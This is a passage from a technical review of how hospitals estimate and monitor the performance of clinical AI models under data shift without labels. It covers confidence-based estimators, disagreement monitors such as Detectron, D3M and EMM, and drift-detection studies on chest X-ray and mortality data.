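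The estimates can rise even when the model fails. If a faulty scanner produced images that the model always classified as healthy with a confidence of 0.99, the model would miss every sick patient. Yet the estimated accuracy would be 0.99 with average confidence and 1.00 with ATC. With DoC it would be 0.88 − (0.92 − 0.99) = 0.95, which is higher than the validation accuracy.

### From accuracy to sensitivity and PPV

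Accuracy is a poor measure for rare conditions. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that flags nobody is 98% accurate, and even a perfect estimate of that accuracy would not reveal that the model misses every sick patient. A hospital needs to know how many sick patients the model misses and how many of its alerts are false.

*Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (2025) extended average confidence to these measures, with confidence intervals. The method estimates the confusion matrix, the table of correct and incorrect flags and non-flags. The mean confidence among flagged patients is the estimated PPV, and the mean confidence among unflagged patients is the estimated negative predictive value (NPV), the share of unflagged patients who do not have the condition.

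Suppose a model flags 150 of 1,000 new patients with a mean confidence of 0.70, and leaves 850 unflagged with a mean confidence of 0.96:

- Flagged with the condition: 150 × 0.70 = 105
- Flagged without it: 150 − 105 = 45
- Unflagged without the condition: 850 × 0.96 = 816
- Unflagged with it (missed): 850 − 816 = 34

The estimated sensitivity is 105 / (105 + 34) = 0.76 and the estimated accuracy is 0.92. If the true NPV is 0.94, 2 points below the estimate, and everything else is right, the model misses 51 patients rather than 34. The true accuracy is then 0.90, less than 2 points below the estimate, but the true sensitivity is 0.67, which is 8 points below.

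Flühmann and colleagues extended DoC and ATC in the same way, to CM-DoC and CM-ATC. CM-DoC adjusts the PPV by the change in mean confidence among flagged patients, and the NPV by the change among unflagged patients. If the validation PPV was 0.74 and mean confidence among flagged patients fell from 0.80 to 0.70, the estimated PPV is 0.74 − 0.10 = 0.64. CM-ATC uses a separate cut-off for each group. Both methods then fill in the confusion matrix as above. They can also estimate the AUROC by repeating the calculation at 100 alert thresholds.

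### A test on chest X-rays from other hospitals

Flühmann and colleagues compared these methods on three public collections of chest X-rays, which together contain almost half a million images. They trained nine models, one for each combination of collection and condition (fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung). They then estimated each model's performance on unseen images from its own collection and on images from the other two, and checked the estimates against the labels.

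The estimated accuracy was off by an average of 0.007 across all methods on images from the same collection, and by about 0.05 on the other collections. The table gives the average error on the other collections for each method and measure. "Simple" means the method applied one overall correction to the measure, without estimating the confusion matrix.

| Method | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | AUROC |
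|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence (CBPE) | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Simple DoC | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Simple ATC | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| CM-DoC | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| CM-ATC | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

CM-ATC did best on most measures, with an error of only 0.03 for accuracy. But its errors of 0.10 for sensitivity and 0.15 for PPV are large. A hospital that got an estimated sensitivity of 0.80 would routinely have to allow for a true value of 0.70. The paper's abstract calls the new methods reliable for clinically relevant measures under shift. These figures support that claim for specificity, but hardly for PPV.

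Even on images from the model's own collection, average confidence estimated PPV with an error of 0.47, compared with 0.02 for accuracy. Flühmann and colleagues attribute the method's poor results to badly calibrated scores. They tried two standard ways of recalibrating the models, but neither consistently improved the estimates.

The benchmark does not compare these methods with the simplest rule, assuming that validation accuracy still holds. If accuracy at the other hospitals differed from validation accuracy by about 0.05 on average, most of the methods would add little to that rule. The study also did not measure how much or in what way the three collections differ, so its average errors can't be matched to particular kinds of shift.

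### When a learned shortcut breaks

Flühmann and colleagues also created shifts of a known kind. In the first experiment, they added two white vertical bars to some X-rays and trained a model to detect fluid around the lungs. In 80% of the training images, the bars were present if the patient had fluid and absent if not. The model could therefore use them as a shortcut, much like the hospital lettering in the pneumonia study described earlier.

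Each test set contained 1,000 images, and the share in which the bars were a correct clue varied from 100% to zero. As this share fell, the model's real performance got worse, and the estimates fell too, because the model's confidence was lower for images with a misleading clue. But the estimates did not fall enough, so every method overestimated performance except when the bars were a correct clue in more than 80% of images. In those test sets, the estimates were too low.

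The estimates stayed too close to the validation result, whether the model's real performance had become worse or better. For a hospital, this is worse than random error of the same size, because the estimates are too optimistic exactly when the model has deteriorated. Simple ATC and CM-ATC came closest to the real performance but had the same bias.

### When prevalence changes

In the second experiment, the share of patients with fluid around the lungs varied from 5% to 95%, compared with 38% in the original data. The patients in each class came from the same pool, so the model's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. ATC and DoC were accurate when the share was near 38% and became less accurate as it moved away in either direction.

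The earlier model with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 shows why. It gave flagged patients a score of 0.67 and everyone else a score of 0.05. These scores were calibrated at a prevalence of 20%, but prevalence then fell to 5%.

| Per 1,000 patients | Estimated by CBPE | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with the condition | 90 | 40 |
| Flagged, without it | 45 | 95 |
| Unflagged, with the condition | 46 | 10 |
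| Unflagged, without it | 819 | 855 |
| Accuracy | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Sensitivity | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| PPV | 0.67 | 0.30 |

The accuracy estimate is off by little more than 1 point, but only because the errors in the table largely cancel. A hospital would expect two-thirds of alerts to be correct, but only 30% are. It would also believe that sensitivity had fallen when it had not. CM-DoC would give the same results, because mean confidence within each group has not changed.

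The estimates are the same as those calculated earlier for this flag rate under the covariate shift assumption. Averaging the model's confidence in effect makes that assumption, because it treats a score of 0.67 as the same risk in any population.

In the X-ray experiment, no method worked well for both sensitivity and PPV. The simple versions of ATC and DoC worked well for sensitivity and other measures that don't depend on prevalence. The confusion-matrix versions were worse for sensitivity and better for PPV, but their PPV errors were still high.

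Flühmann and colleagues recommend combining performance estimation with methods that detect shift and identify its type. A hospital that knew it had pure prevalence shift could estimate the new prevalence from the flag rate and correct the scores. But it would have to rule out a loss of sensitivity, which can lower the flag rate as much as a fall in prevalence does.

### Separate calibration for each diagnosis

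Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, combined several of these ideas in a free software tool called MOVAL. Its main feature is class-wise calibration, a separate correction for each answer the model can give. In 2022, the same group introduced this method for estimating accuracy, and CM-ATC builds on that work.

Models trained mostly on one class tend to be overconfident when they predict the common class and underconfident when they predict a rare one. A single correction for all patients can match the overall accuracy while making the rare class worse. Take a skin lesion model that gave these results on 1,000 validation images:

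| Model's answer | Images | Mean confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 900 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Melanoma | 100 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.933 | 0.908 |

Ordinary DoC subtracts 0.025 from every confidence. This leaves "benign" too high at 0.945 and lowers "melanoma" to 0.575, further from its true accuracy. Class-wise DoC subtracts 0.05 from "benign" and adds 0.20 to "melanoma", so both match their true accuracies.

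Suppose the model answers "melanoma" for 30% of images at another clinic, and its mean confidence for each answer is unchanged. Ordinary DoC estimates an accuracy of 0.70 × 0.945 + 0.30 × 0.575 = 0.83. The class-wise version estimates 0.70 × 0.92 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.88. The second estimate is right if each answer is correct as often as before, which is again an assumption about the new patients.

MOVAL also uses an ensemble. Besides the probability of the most likely class, MOVAL calculates confidence from the model's outputs in three other ways. One is based on entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the possible answers. A model that gives 0.6 to melanoma and 0.4 to one other diagnosis has lower entropy than one that gives 0.6 to melanoma and divides the rest among six. The ensemble calibrates three estimators separately and averages the resulting probabilities.

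For a yes-or-no diagnosis, ATC gives the same estimate with entropy as with ordinary confidence, because both rank patients in the same order.

### How much MOVAL reduced the error

Li and colleagues report results for six tasks and 6,572 test settings. In two of the tasks, models classified everyday photographs, and in a third they classified skin lesions into seven types. In the other three, they outlined brain lesions, the prostate or parts of the heart on MRI scans.

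For the outlining tasks, the main measure was the F1-score, which is twice the number of pixels shared by the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two outlines' pixel counts. MOVAL estimates this score from the model's confidence in each pixel, without using the expert's outline.

The experiments compared the MOVAL ensemble with average confidence and ATC, both with and without temperature scaling, and with DoC. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw outputs by a constant before they become probabilities. Here the constant was chosen so that mean confidence matched validation accuracy. Across the classification tasks, the ensemble reduced the average error in estimated accuracy by 36%, from 4.9 points with the best existing method to 3.1. In the outlining tasks, it reduced the error in the estimated F1-score by about half.

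The gains for other measures were smaller, and the remaining errors were large. In the classification tasks, the error for sensitivity fell from 19.4 to 15.8 points, and for PPV from 27.3 to 24.1. Li and colleagues advise treating MOVAL's PPV estimates only as a rough guide if the condition is very rare or its prevalence has changed, and checking them on a small labelled sample.

Of the 449 shifts in the main comparisons, 421 are artificial alterations such as blur, noise or rotation, and the other 28 use images from different institutions or scanners. The table compares average errors, in percentage points, for two of the medical tasks.

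| Method | Skin lesions: accuracy at 7 other institutions | Brain lesions: F1-score after 83 artificial alterations | Brain lesions: F1-score on 12 other scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 20.8 | 23.2 | 51.8 |
| With temperature scaling | 11.0 | 20.9 | 49.3 |
| DoC | 15.3 | 23.1 | 51.7 |
| ATC | 8.3 | 15.3 | 40.5 |
| ATC with temperature scaling | 6.9 | 15.3 | 40.5 |
| MOVAL ensemble | 3.9 | 2.1 | 25.5 |

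MOVAL was clearly the best method in all three columns. For skin lesions, it reduced the error by 43%, to a level that could be useful. For brain lesions, however, its error was 2.1 points on artificially altered images but 25.5 points on scans from other machines. A developer who had tested the tool only on altered images would have trusted it far too much.

One of the individual class-wise estimators, based on a different confidence score, had an error of 16.8 points on the same scanners. A hospital without labels could not have known to use that estimator. Li and colleagues also chose a different ensemble for each task and measure. If the test results influenced those choices, the reported gains are somewhat too high.

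MOVAL is meant mainly for acquisition shift. According to Li and colleagues, it works best when the new images come from similar regions and demographic groups, with similar disease patterns and the same definitions of disease. Many new patient populations don't meet these conditions. The class-wise method is less sensitive to changes in prevalence than its predecessors, but is still affected by them. On photographs from only the two rarest of ten categories, class-wise calibration reduced the average error in estimated accuracy from 27.0 to 21.7 points.

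MOVAL needs only about 60 labelled examples of each class to set up. Li and colleagues recommend a manual review or more labels if estimated performance falls below the hospital's limit, if the different confidence scores disagree, or if the estimated mix of diagnoses is far from that in the validation data. Even when the estimates are high, hospitals still need ordinary validation, because MOVAL can't confirm that its calibration still holds.

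### Whether the error is small enough to act on

Whether an average absolute error of 0.05 is acceptable depends on how large a drop in accuracy the hospital wants to detect. Suppose it wants to act if accuracy falls from 0.88 to below 0.83. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, an average absolute error of 0.05 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.063. The table shows which estimates would make the hospital roughly 95% confident that the true accuracy is above or below 0.83.

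| Average error of the estimate | Accuracy is below 0.83 if the estimate is under | Accuracy is above 0.83 if the estimate is over |
|---|---|---|
| 0.007 (all methods, same X-ray collection) | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 0.028 (CM-ATC, other collections) | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| 0.05 (all methods, other collections) | 0.73 | 0.93 |

With an average error of 0.05, the estimate would have to exceed 0.93 to rule out an unacceptable loss. That is above the validation accuracy of 0.88, so even an estimate of no change would not be enough. In the second and third rows, the estimates from the first example (0.85, 0.81 and 0.79) would not show whether the loss was acceptable. In the first row, average confidence would indicate that the loss was acceptable, while DoC and ATC would indicate that it was not.

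The small errors in the first row come from data that closely resemble the validation data, where a hospital has the least reason to expect performance to fall. The table also probably makes high estimates look more reliable than they are, because the estimates in the shortcut experiment were too high when performance had fallen.

A low accuracy estimate can still justify a small follow-up check. If accuracy appears to have dropped by 7 points, reviewing the records of 100 patients takes little effort compared with the harm of leaving a failing model in use. Withdrawing a useful tool would require a much larger estimated drop or other evidence. With errors of this size, a high estimate from a new hospital does not justify cancelling a planned check.

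Label-free methods can also be judged by how many labels it would take to match their precision. If the true accuracy is about 0.81, confirmed diagnoses for 40 randomly chosen patients give an estimate with the same standard deviation as the average label-free method achieved on other collections. Matching CM-ATC would take about 130 patients. In radiology, where a specialist can often confirm a finding by reading the image again, that may be a few days' work. In breast screening, collecting the same number of labels could take years, and until then a hospital may have only a rough estimate from the model's confidence.

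## Experiments with disagreement between models

Two models can perform equally well on a hospital's past patients and still give different answers for new ones. Suppose nearly every past patient with heart disease had both chest pain and an abnormal ECG, and nearly every healthy patient had neither. A model that flags chest pain and a model that flags abnormal ECGs would be about equally accurate on these patients. At a clinic where many patients have chest pain but normal ECGs, the two models would disagree about those patients, and no one could tell from the training data which model was right.

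Disagreement monitors compare a hospital's tool with a second model and use disagreement between them as a warning sign. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no diagnosis, one of them is wrong, so if they disagree about 20% of patients, their error rates add up to at least 20%. But the second model could have made all of those errors, so disagreement alone doesn't prove that the hospital's tool got worse.

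### Detectron: training models to disagree

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, introduced a method called Detectron, which tries to produce disagreement on purpose. With 50 new patients and a yes-or-no diagnosis, it works like this:

1. Add the 50 new patients to the tool's original training data, each labelled with the opposite of the tool's answer.
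2. Train a second model of the same type on this mixture. Each new patient has a weight of 1/51, so all 50 together count for less than one original patient. Stop early if performance on held-out original patients drops by more than 5%.
3. Set aside the new patients on whom the second model disagrees with the tool, and train another model to disagree on the rest. Continue up to five models.
4. Calculate the disagreement rate, which is the share of the 50 patients for whom at least one model contradicted the tool.

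This rate is above zero even for familiar patients, because a flexible model can memorise some reversed labels. To find the normal level, the hospital runs the same procedure 100 times on sets of 50 unseen patients from the original population. If the models disagree with the tool on at most 11 patients in 95 of those rounds, the alarm is set to go off when they disagree on 12 or more of the new patients.

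A second version averages the probabilities from the tool and the other models, then uses a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the entropy of these averages between new and original patients.

Ginsberg and colleagues tested both versions on two medical datasets. In one, the tool predicted heart disease from nine simple measurements. The original patients came from Cleveland and Hungary, and the new patients came from Switzerland and Long Beach. In the other, the tool identified cancer in small images of lymph node tissue, and the new images came from a different hospital. The table shows how often each method detected the change, with the false-alarm rate set to 5%.

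| Method | Heart disease: 10 / 20 / 50 patients | Tissue: 10 / 20 / 50 images |
|---|---|---|
| Test on the model's outputs | 13% / 22% / 46% | 16% / 38% / 87% |
| Classifier that separates old from new data | 15% / 51% / 98% | 11% / 59% / 59% |
| Disagreement in an ordinary ensemble | 2% / 0% / 32% | 10% / 11% / 13% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 24% / 57% / 82% | 97% / 100% / 96% |
| Detectron, entropy | 45% / 88% / 100% | 97% / 100% / 100% |

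The ordinary ensemble consists of models trained separately on the original data, without being trained to disagree. It almost never detected that the new hospital's tissue images differed from the original data, while Detectron nearly always did. Training models to disagree is much more effective than relying on disagreement to arise by itself, because models trained on the same data can easily make the same predictions in unfamiliar cases.

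Performance fell in all of these shifts, so the experiments can't show whether Detectron also raises an alarm when a change is harmless. Ginsberg and colleagues warn that if a false alarm keeps a hospital from using a tool that would have worked, the hospital's patients may receive worse care than patients elsewhere.

### D3M: drawing alternative answers at random

Detectron needs the original training data and several new models for every check. Hospitals often can't keep that data because it contains private records. D3M, the monitor by Nguyen and colleagues, does its training before deployment. Its neural network produces a range of possible scores for each patient, and the tool's answer comes from their average.

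To find the normal level of disagreement, D3M takes a sample of, say, 200 patients from the original population. For each patient, it draws a score from the range, converts it into a probability and draws a random answer with that probability. It then counts how many of the 200 answers differ from the tool's. It repeats these steps 5,000 times on the same sample and keeps the highest disagreement rate. It does this for 1,000 samples, which gives 1,000 maximum rates.

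After deployment, D3M calculates the maximum for 200 new patients. The alarm goes off if this maximum falls within the top 5% of the recorded maximums, or the top 10% if the hospital tolerates more false alarms.

With the settings that Nguyen and colleagues used for hospital records, the chance that a random answer differs from the tool's equals 1 minus the tool's confidence. If the tool's confidence is 0.95 for all 200 patients, about 10 answers differ in a typical draw and about 23 in the most extreme of 5,000 draws. If confidence drops to 0.90, about 37 differ in the most extreme draw. D3M therefore closely resembles the methods that average a single model's confidence, and it will also miss failures in which the model is confident but wrong.

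### What the guarantee covers

Nguyen and colleagues prove their guarantee for an idealised D3M. This version searches through all models that do well on the original patients and finds the one that disagrees most with the tool. If α is the chosen false-alarm rate and n is the number of training patients, then after a harmless shift:

false-alarm rate ≤ α + (1 − α) × C × exp(d − nε₀²)

Here C is a constant, d measures how flexible the type of model is, and ε₀ is a safety margin in the error rate. The second term becomes negligible with enough training patients, but that can take a very large number. Even a linear score with 900 inputs, as many as in the hospital data below, has d = 901. With the 72,316 patients in the training period and a margin of 0.05, nε₀² is only 181, so the limit is far above 100% and guarantees nothing. The alarm may still work well, but only experiments can show whether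 it does.

The proof also shows that the method can detect harmful shifts, given enough new patients. The number required grows with 1 / (ξ − 2ε)², where ξ is the largest rise in disagreement and ε is the tool's original error rate. For a tool that is wrong about 5% of patients, this formula therefore applies only if disagreement rises by more than 10 percentage points. The method can't reliably detect harmful shifts in which the greatest possible disagreement is no higher among new patients than among old ones.

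All of this assumes that the relation between inputs and disease stays the same, and that identical records always lead to the same outcome. The second assumption is unrealistic for predicting death, since one patient may die while another with the same records survives.

In the proof, "harmful" also has a special meaning, which is that some model that did well on the original patients disagrees more with the tool on the new ones. Under the assumptions above, a real rise in the tool's error rate always produces such a model, but such a model can also exist when the error rate hasn't risen. According to the preprint, a rise in disagreement of at least 2(κ + ε) would guarantee a rise in error, where κ is an upper limit on the distance between the two populations, measured as the largest difference in the share of any group of patients. This condition can never be met, because the patients on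 whom two models disagree are one such group, so their share can't rise by more than κ. An alarm from even the idealised D3M is therefore a reason to check the tool, but doesn't prove that its performance fell.

### D3M on hospital records

The clinical test used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. The model used laboratory results, vital signs, diagnoses and other data to predict death within 14 days.

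For the harmless shift, Nguyen and colleagues trained the model on patients admitted before mid-2017 and monitored it in half-year periods from 2018 to 2021. Performance hardly fell, so any alarm was false. With the limit set to 5%, D3M gave few false alarms, and fewer than the comparison methods, though the paper reports these rates only in a graph. The low false-alarm rate is still the most useful result here, because ordinary drift alarms tend to go off even when a shift is harmless.

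To create the harmful shift, the researchers trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died, and gradually replaced the test patients with people over 85, of whom 7.8% died. The model's performance clearly dropped, and D3M and every other method detected the change. A change this drastic can't be used to tell which method is best, and a hospital would probably notice it without an alarm.

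D3M was less reliable on small samples. In the heart disease data, it detected the shift 38% of the time with 10 patients, 25% with 20, 69% with 50 and 99% with 200. With 50 patients, the detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between training runs, so two hospitals that used the same training procedure could get very different detection rates.

Even these figures make D3M look somewhat better than it is. Nguyen and colleagues chose its settings partly by how well they detected the shift, which a hospital can't do for a shift that hasn't happened yet. They also left out training runs with false-alarm rates above 10% on familiar data. D3M's false-alarm limit was 10%, while the detection rates listed for the other methods come from Ginsberg and colleagues, who used a limit of 5%.

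### Five models that check a commercial tool

Detectron and D3M produce one result for a whole group of patients. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, used disagreement to grade individual answers. They monitored an FDA-cleared tool that detects bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. Hospitals can see only the tool's answer ("bleeding" or "no bleeding") and the slices of the scan it marks as suspicious, not how it works inside.

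The ensembled monitoring model (EMM) consists of five neural networks, which the researchers trained for the same task on 18,370 public scans. Each network gives its own answer, and the number that agree with the tool determines how far a radiologist should trust it:

| Tool's answer | More confidence than usual | Usual confidence | Less confidence than usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | 5 agree | 3 or 4 agree | 0 to 2 agree |
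| No bleeding | 5 agree | 1 to 4 agree | 0 agree |

Fang and colleagues tested the system on 2,919 scans collected at Stanford, 45% of which showed bleeding. The tool misclassified 20% of them. Its error rate was 9% when all five networks agreed with it and 35% when at least one disagreed. Agreement is informative, but 9% is a high error rate for answers that radiologists are supposed to trust more than usual.

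The benefit depends on how common bleeding is. Fang and colleagues resampled the scans to prevalences of 30%, 15% and 5%, and assumed that radiologists would correct every error among the answers graded "less confidence". They compared the relative gain in accuracy with the rate of false alarms, meaning correct answers that radiologists would review unnecessarily. The two percentages have different denominators, so the table also converts them to counts. The conversion treats false alarms as a share of all scans, which fits how they vary with prevalence.

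| Tool's answer | Prevalence | Relative gain in accuracy | Errors caught per 1,000 scans | Unnecessary reviews per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | 30% | 4.7% | 8 | 9 |
| Bleeding | 15% | 11% | 10 | 5 |
| Bleeding | 5% | 38% | 11 | 1 |
| No bleeding | 30% | 3.4% | 23 | 11 |
| No bleeding | 15% | 1.4% | 11 | 13 |
| No bleeding | 5% | 0.41% | 4 | 14 |

Fang and colleagues conclude that the alerts are worthwhile for "bleeding" answers at every prevalence, but for "no bleeding" answers only at 30%. Judging by the counts, however, alerts on "no bleeding" answers may also be worthwhile at a prevalence of 5%. Radiologists would review 18 of these answers per 1,000 scans and find 4 missed bleeds. Many hospitals would surely accept the 14 unnecessary reviews, because a missed bleed can kill. The gain would be smaller if radiologists also overlooked some of these bleeds, or would have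 found some without the alert.

The study did not test whether EMM can detect a decline over time, although it suggests tracking the level of agreement from week to week. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) reports that EMM's own performance differed by gender, age and race, so the monitor may get worse along with the tool if a hospital's population changes.

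### When all the models are wrong together

Suppose a tool and five monitoring models examine 1,000 scans with bleeding. In 900 of them the bleed is clear, and each model misses 10% of these independently of the others. In the other 100, the bleed is so faint that every model misses it.

The tool misses 90 clear bleeds and 100 faint ones. When it misses a clear bleed, the chance that all five monitors miss it too is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, so practically all 90 produce some disagreement. All five monitors also miss the 100 faint bleeds, so more than half of the tool's misses produce no disagreement, and adding more models of the same kind would not change that.

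Now suppose the patients change, and 300 of the 1,000 bleeds are faint. The tool misses 370 bleeds instead of 190. But the models disagree only about clear bleeds, so the share of bleeds with any disagreement falls from 42% to 33%. A hospital that tracked disagreement would see an apparent improvement even though the number of missed bleeds had nearly doubled.

In the CT study, the tool missed 532 of 1,315 bleeds, and in 117 of those cases (22%) all five networks agreed that there was no bleeding. (These figures assume that the paper's "positive" and "negative" counts are the tool's answers, because that reading matches its totals.) If the networks had made their mistakes independently, each would have had to miss about 74% of bleeds to produce so many unanimous errors. A shared weakness is far more plausible, and Fang and colleagues found that these errors mostly involved extremely subtle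 bleeds or other features that looked like bleeding.

Models trained on the same scans may also learn the same mistakes. The commercial tool's training data are secret, so the researchers could not rule out that it was trained on the same public collection as the monitors.

Training models to disagree doesn't solve this problem. If a faint bleed looks the same as a healthy scan, a Detectron model can't label it "bleeding" without also mislabeling healthy patients in the original data, which its training discourages.

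### Tools that write free text

The three methods above all monitor models that choose from a fixed list of answers. Language models instead write summaries, letters or reports. Two such texts can mean the same thing even if they share few words, and adding the word "no" can reverse a text's meaning. A monitor therefore has to compare what the texts mean, for example by having the model write the same summary ten times and checking whether each version lists the same drugs.

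Having a model summarize the same record several times can reveal mistakes that it makes only some of the time. If it adds a drug that the patient doesn't take in 30% of its summaries, there is a 97% chance that ten summaries will contradict each other. If it adds the drug in 99% of them, there is a 90% chance that all ten will contain the same mistake. A second language model might catch that mistake, unless it misreads the record in the same way.

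The results for Detectron, D3M and EMM don't show how often either check would work on real patient records. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) covers the reverse arrangement, in which several language models assess a clinical AI triage tool. Even if that arrangement were tested successfully, it would still be unclear whether agreement can reveal errors in text that language models write themselves.

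## Monitoring tested on hospital records over time

Most of the shifts in the experiments so far were artificial or came from comparing two sets of hospital data. A hospital that monitors a tool receives patients continuously and doesn't know when a change will come. Researchers can imitate this with old records by sorting them by date, running the monitor with only the data available at each point, and comparing its alarms with the tool's performance as measured from patient outcomes.

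Such a replay can show how many alarms were false and how much warning the others gave. A monitor that reacts to changed data can't go off before the data change, and a sudden change that harms the model's performance does so immediately. The alarm therefore usually comes after performance has begun to fall, but it may still come before patient outcomes reveal the loss. Suppose sensitivity falls on 1 March, the alarm goes off on 20 March, and enough diagnoses to show the loss arrive by 1 June. The alarm comes 19 days after the fall, but about ten weeks before the hospital could have detected it from diagnoses. An alarm can come before the loss is large enough to matter only if the population changes gradually.

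### Chest X-rays before and during COVID-19

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. The model detected 14 findings, and the researchers had fine-tuned it on local images from 2016. A program extracted the labels from the radiologists' reports.

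Because of the pandemic, hazy patches in both lungs, previously uncommon, became frequent in the images from March 2020, and fewer people came to hospital with other diseases. Both changes were obvious to radiologists.

The study compared three detectors, all based on the MMD test described earlier. One compares images after a neural network has reduced each to 512 numbers, another compares the model's 14 output scores, and the third uses both. For the pandemic, each test compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between them. If too few patients came in a period to provide 500 images, the researchers lengthened it until it did.

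The combined detector went off after the first wave began, and again after it ended. Kore and colleagues mention a delay but do not give its length. They show pandemic results only for the combined detector, so readers can't tell which of the three detectors responded fastest. Some delay is unavoidable with this method, because a 30-day period that ends two weeks into the wave still consists mostly of images from before it.

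The reference period also moves forward in time. Three months after a lasting change, both periods contain only images from after the change, and the alarm stops even though the model still receives images unlike those it was trained on. The absence of an alarm therefore doesn't mean that the data are back to normal.

### A false alarm or a hidden failure

The model's AUROC, averaged over the 14 findings, hardly changed during the first wave. One interpretation is that the data changed without hurting the model's performance, so the alarm was a false warning of a drop in performance.

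The other reading is that the average hid a failure. If the AUROC for one finding fell by 0.14 and the other 13 stayed the same, the average would fall by only 0.01. Kore and colleagues found some support for this in a separate experiment, in which they increased the share of images from one hospital site. The averaged measures changed by less than 3%, while the F1-scores of individual findings, which combine sensitivity and PPV, moved more. But the individual scores were also noisy, and the paper gives only the average AUROC for the pandemic, so its results don't show which reading is right.

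The AUROC could also have missed the failures that the pandemic was most likely to cause. The model had no category for COVID-19, so calling a COVID-19 patient healthy counted as an error only if the radiologist's report mentioned one of the 14 findings. The program that extracted the labels may also have become less accurate if radiologists described the new disease in unfamiliar ways.

Under both readings, the practical response for a hospital is to measure performance again, separately for each finding. Kore and colleagues likewise recommend treating an alarm as a reason to re-evaluate the model.

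They argue that an alarm can help even when a hospital already collects labels. In their example, a hospital checks alerts for 90 men and 10 women every month and finds that 7 of the men's alerts and 2 of the women's are false, or 9% overall. If the population changes to 90% women but the hospital keeps checking the same mix, it will still find 9%. The true share of false alerts would be about 19% (0.90 × 20% + 0.10 × 7.8%). The paper gives 23%, which does not follow from its counts. With an alarm for changes in the patient mix, the hospital would know to change its sample.

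### How many images an alarm needs

In the experiments with artificial changes, Kore and colleagues compared samples of 4,000 images and replaced part of the newer sample with images from a single patient group. The combined detector flagged a change when they replaced 5% of the sample with images from patients aged 18 to 35. For patients aged 65 or older, they had to replace 30% before the detector flagged a change.

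The difference is smaller than these percentages suggest. The replacement raised young adults' share of patients from 6% to about 11%, and the older group's from 62% to about 73%. Measured by change in share, the detector was therefore about twice as sensitive to the younger group. But it responded better to extra inpatients (57% of patients) than to extra outpatients (19%), so rarer groups were not always easier to detect. Kore and colleagues could not explain these differences, and they warn that alarms may protect some groups better than others.

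The alarm was much less sensitive with smaller samples. With 4,000 images, it went off when the researchers replaced 40% of the sample with men, but with 500 images it did not go off even at 50%. If half of the original patients were men, the 50% replacement would have raised the share of men to 75% without setting off the alarm. The pandemic tests also used 500 images, so the X-rays must have changed a lot to set it off.

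Trillium produced about 4,000 usable X-rays a month. A hospital a tenth of that size would need about ten months to collect as many.

### A mortality model in seven Toronto hospitals

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied 143,049 patients on general medical wards between 2010 and 2020. Their model used 91 inputs, such as laboratory tests and transfusions, to predict each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks.

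The researchers tried several monitors on artificial changes and chose one that applies the MMD test to the model's outputs. They call the use of outputs black-box shift estimation, after a method that estimates prevalence from a model's outputs, but their monitor tests only whether the outputs differ. They then compared pairs of patient groups they expected to differ.

| Change | Alarm | Reported change in AUROC |
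|---|---|---|
| To only men or only women | No | – |
| To age groups under 65 | Yes, more strongly for younger groups | – |
| To patients from nursing homes or other acute-care hospitals | Yes | – |
| From community to academic hospitals | Yes | −0.05 for patients aged 65 or older, +0.07 for younger patients |
| From academic to community hospitals | No | – |
| More sensitive troponin test at two hospitals | No | – |
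| Different number of BNP tests at one hospital | Yes | −0.12 for respiratory diseases, −0.26 for nervous system diseases |
| Different number of D-dimer tests at one hospital | Yes | −0.12 for respiratory diseases, −0.16 for digestive diseases |
| To the COVID-19 period as a whole | No | – |

Troponin and BNP are blood tests for heart damage and heart failure, and D-dimer is a blood test for clots. A dash means the main text gives no figure, though it does report that the flagged shifts lowered the AUROC, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), or both. The AUPRC summarises PPV across all levels of sensitivity and tends to be lower when the outcome is rarer, so the drop of 0.26 among younger patients at academic hospitals may partly reflect fewer deaths.

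A new troponin test that measured differently did not set off the alarm, but changes in how often doctors ordered the other two tests did, presumably because only these altered the model's scores enough. Some of the losses after these changes may be due to chance, because the researchers examined many diagnoses and some groups were small. For the D-dimer comparison, the new data had only one cancer patient for every 30 in the old data.

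*Diagnosing and remediating harmful data shifts*, a 2023 preprint of the study, comes closer to counting false alarms. It calls a shift "harmful" if the data differ significantly, whether or not patients are injured or the model performs worse. Five flagged shifts, including the one from daytime to night-time admissions, came with worse performance. A sixth, to patients aged 45 to 64, did not lower the AUROC. One false alarm in six would be a good result, but the researchers picked comparisons in which they expected problems. In routine use, where most weeks bring no important change, a larger share of the alarms would probably be false.

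### What is known about the timing

Subasri and colleagues also ran the monitor each day on the most recent 14 days of data. It raised an alarm in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19 and Ontario's first lockdown. The comparison with the whole COVID-19 period had found no shift, which can happen when a change is brief relative to the period tested.

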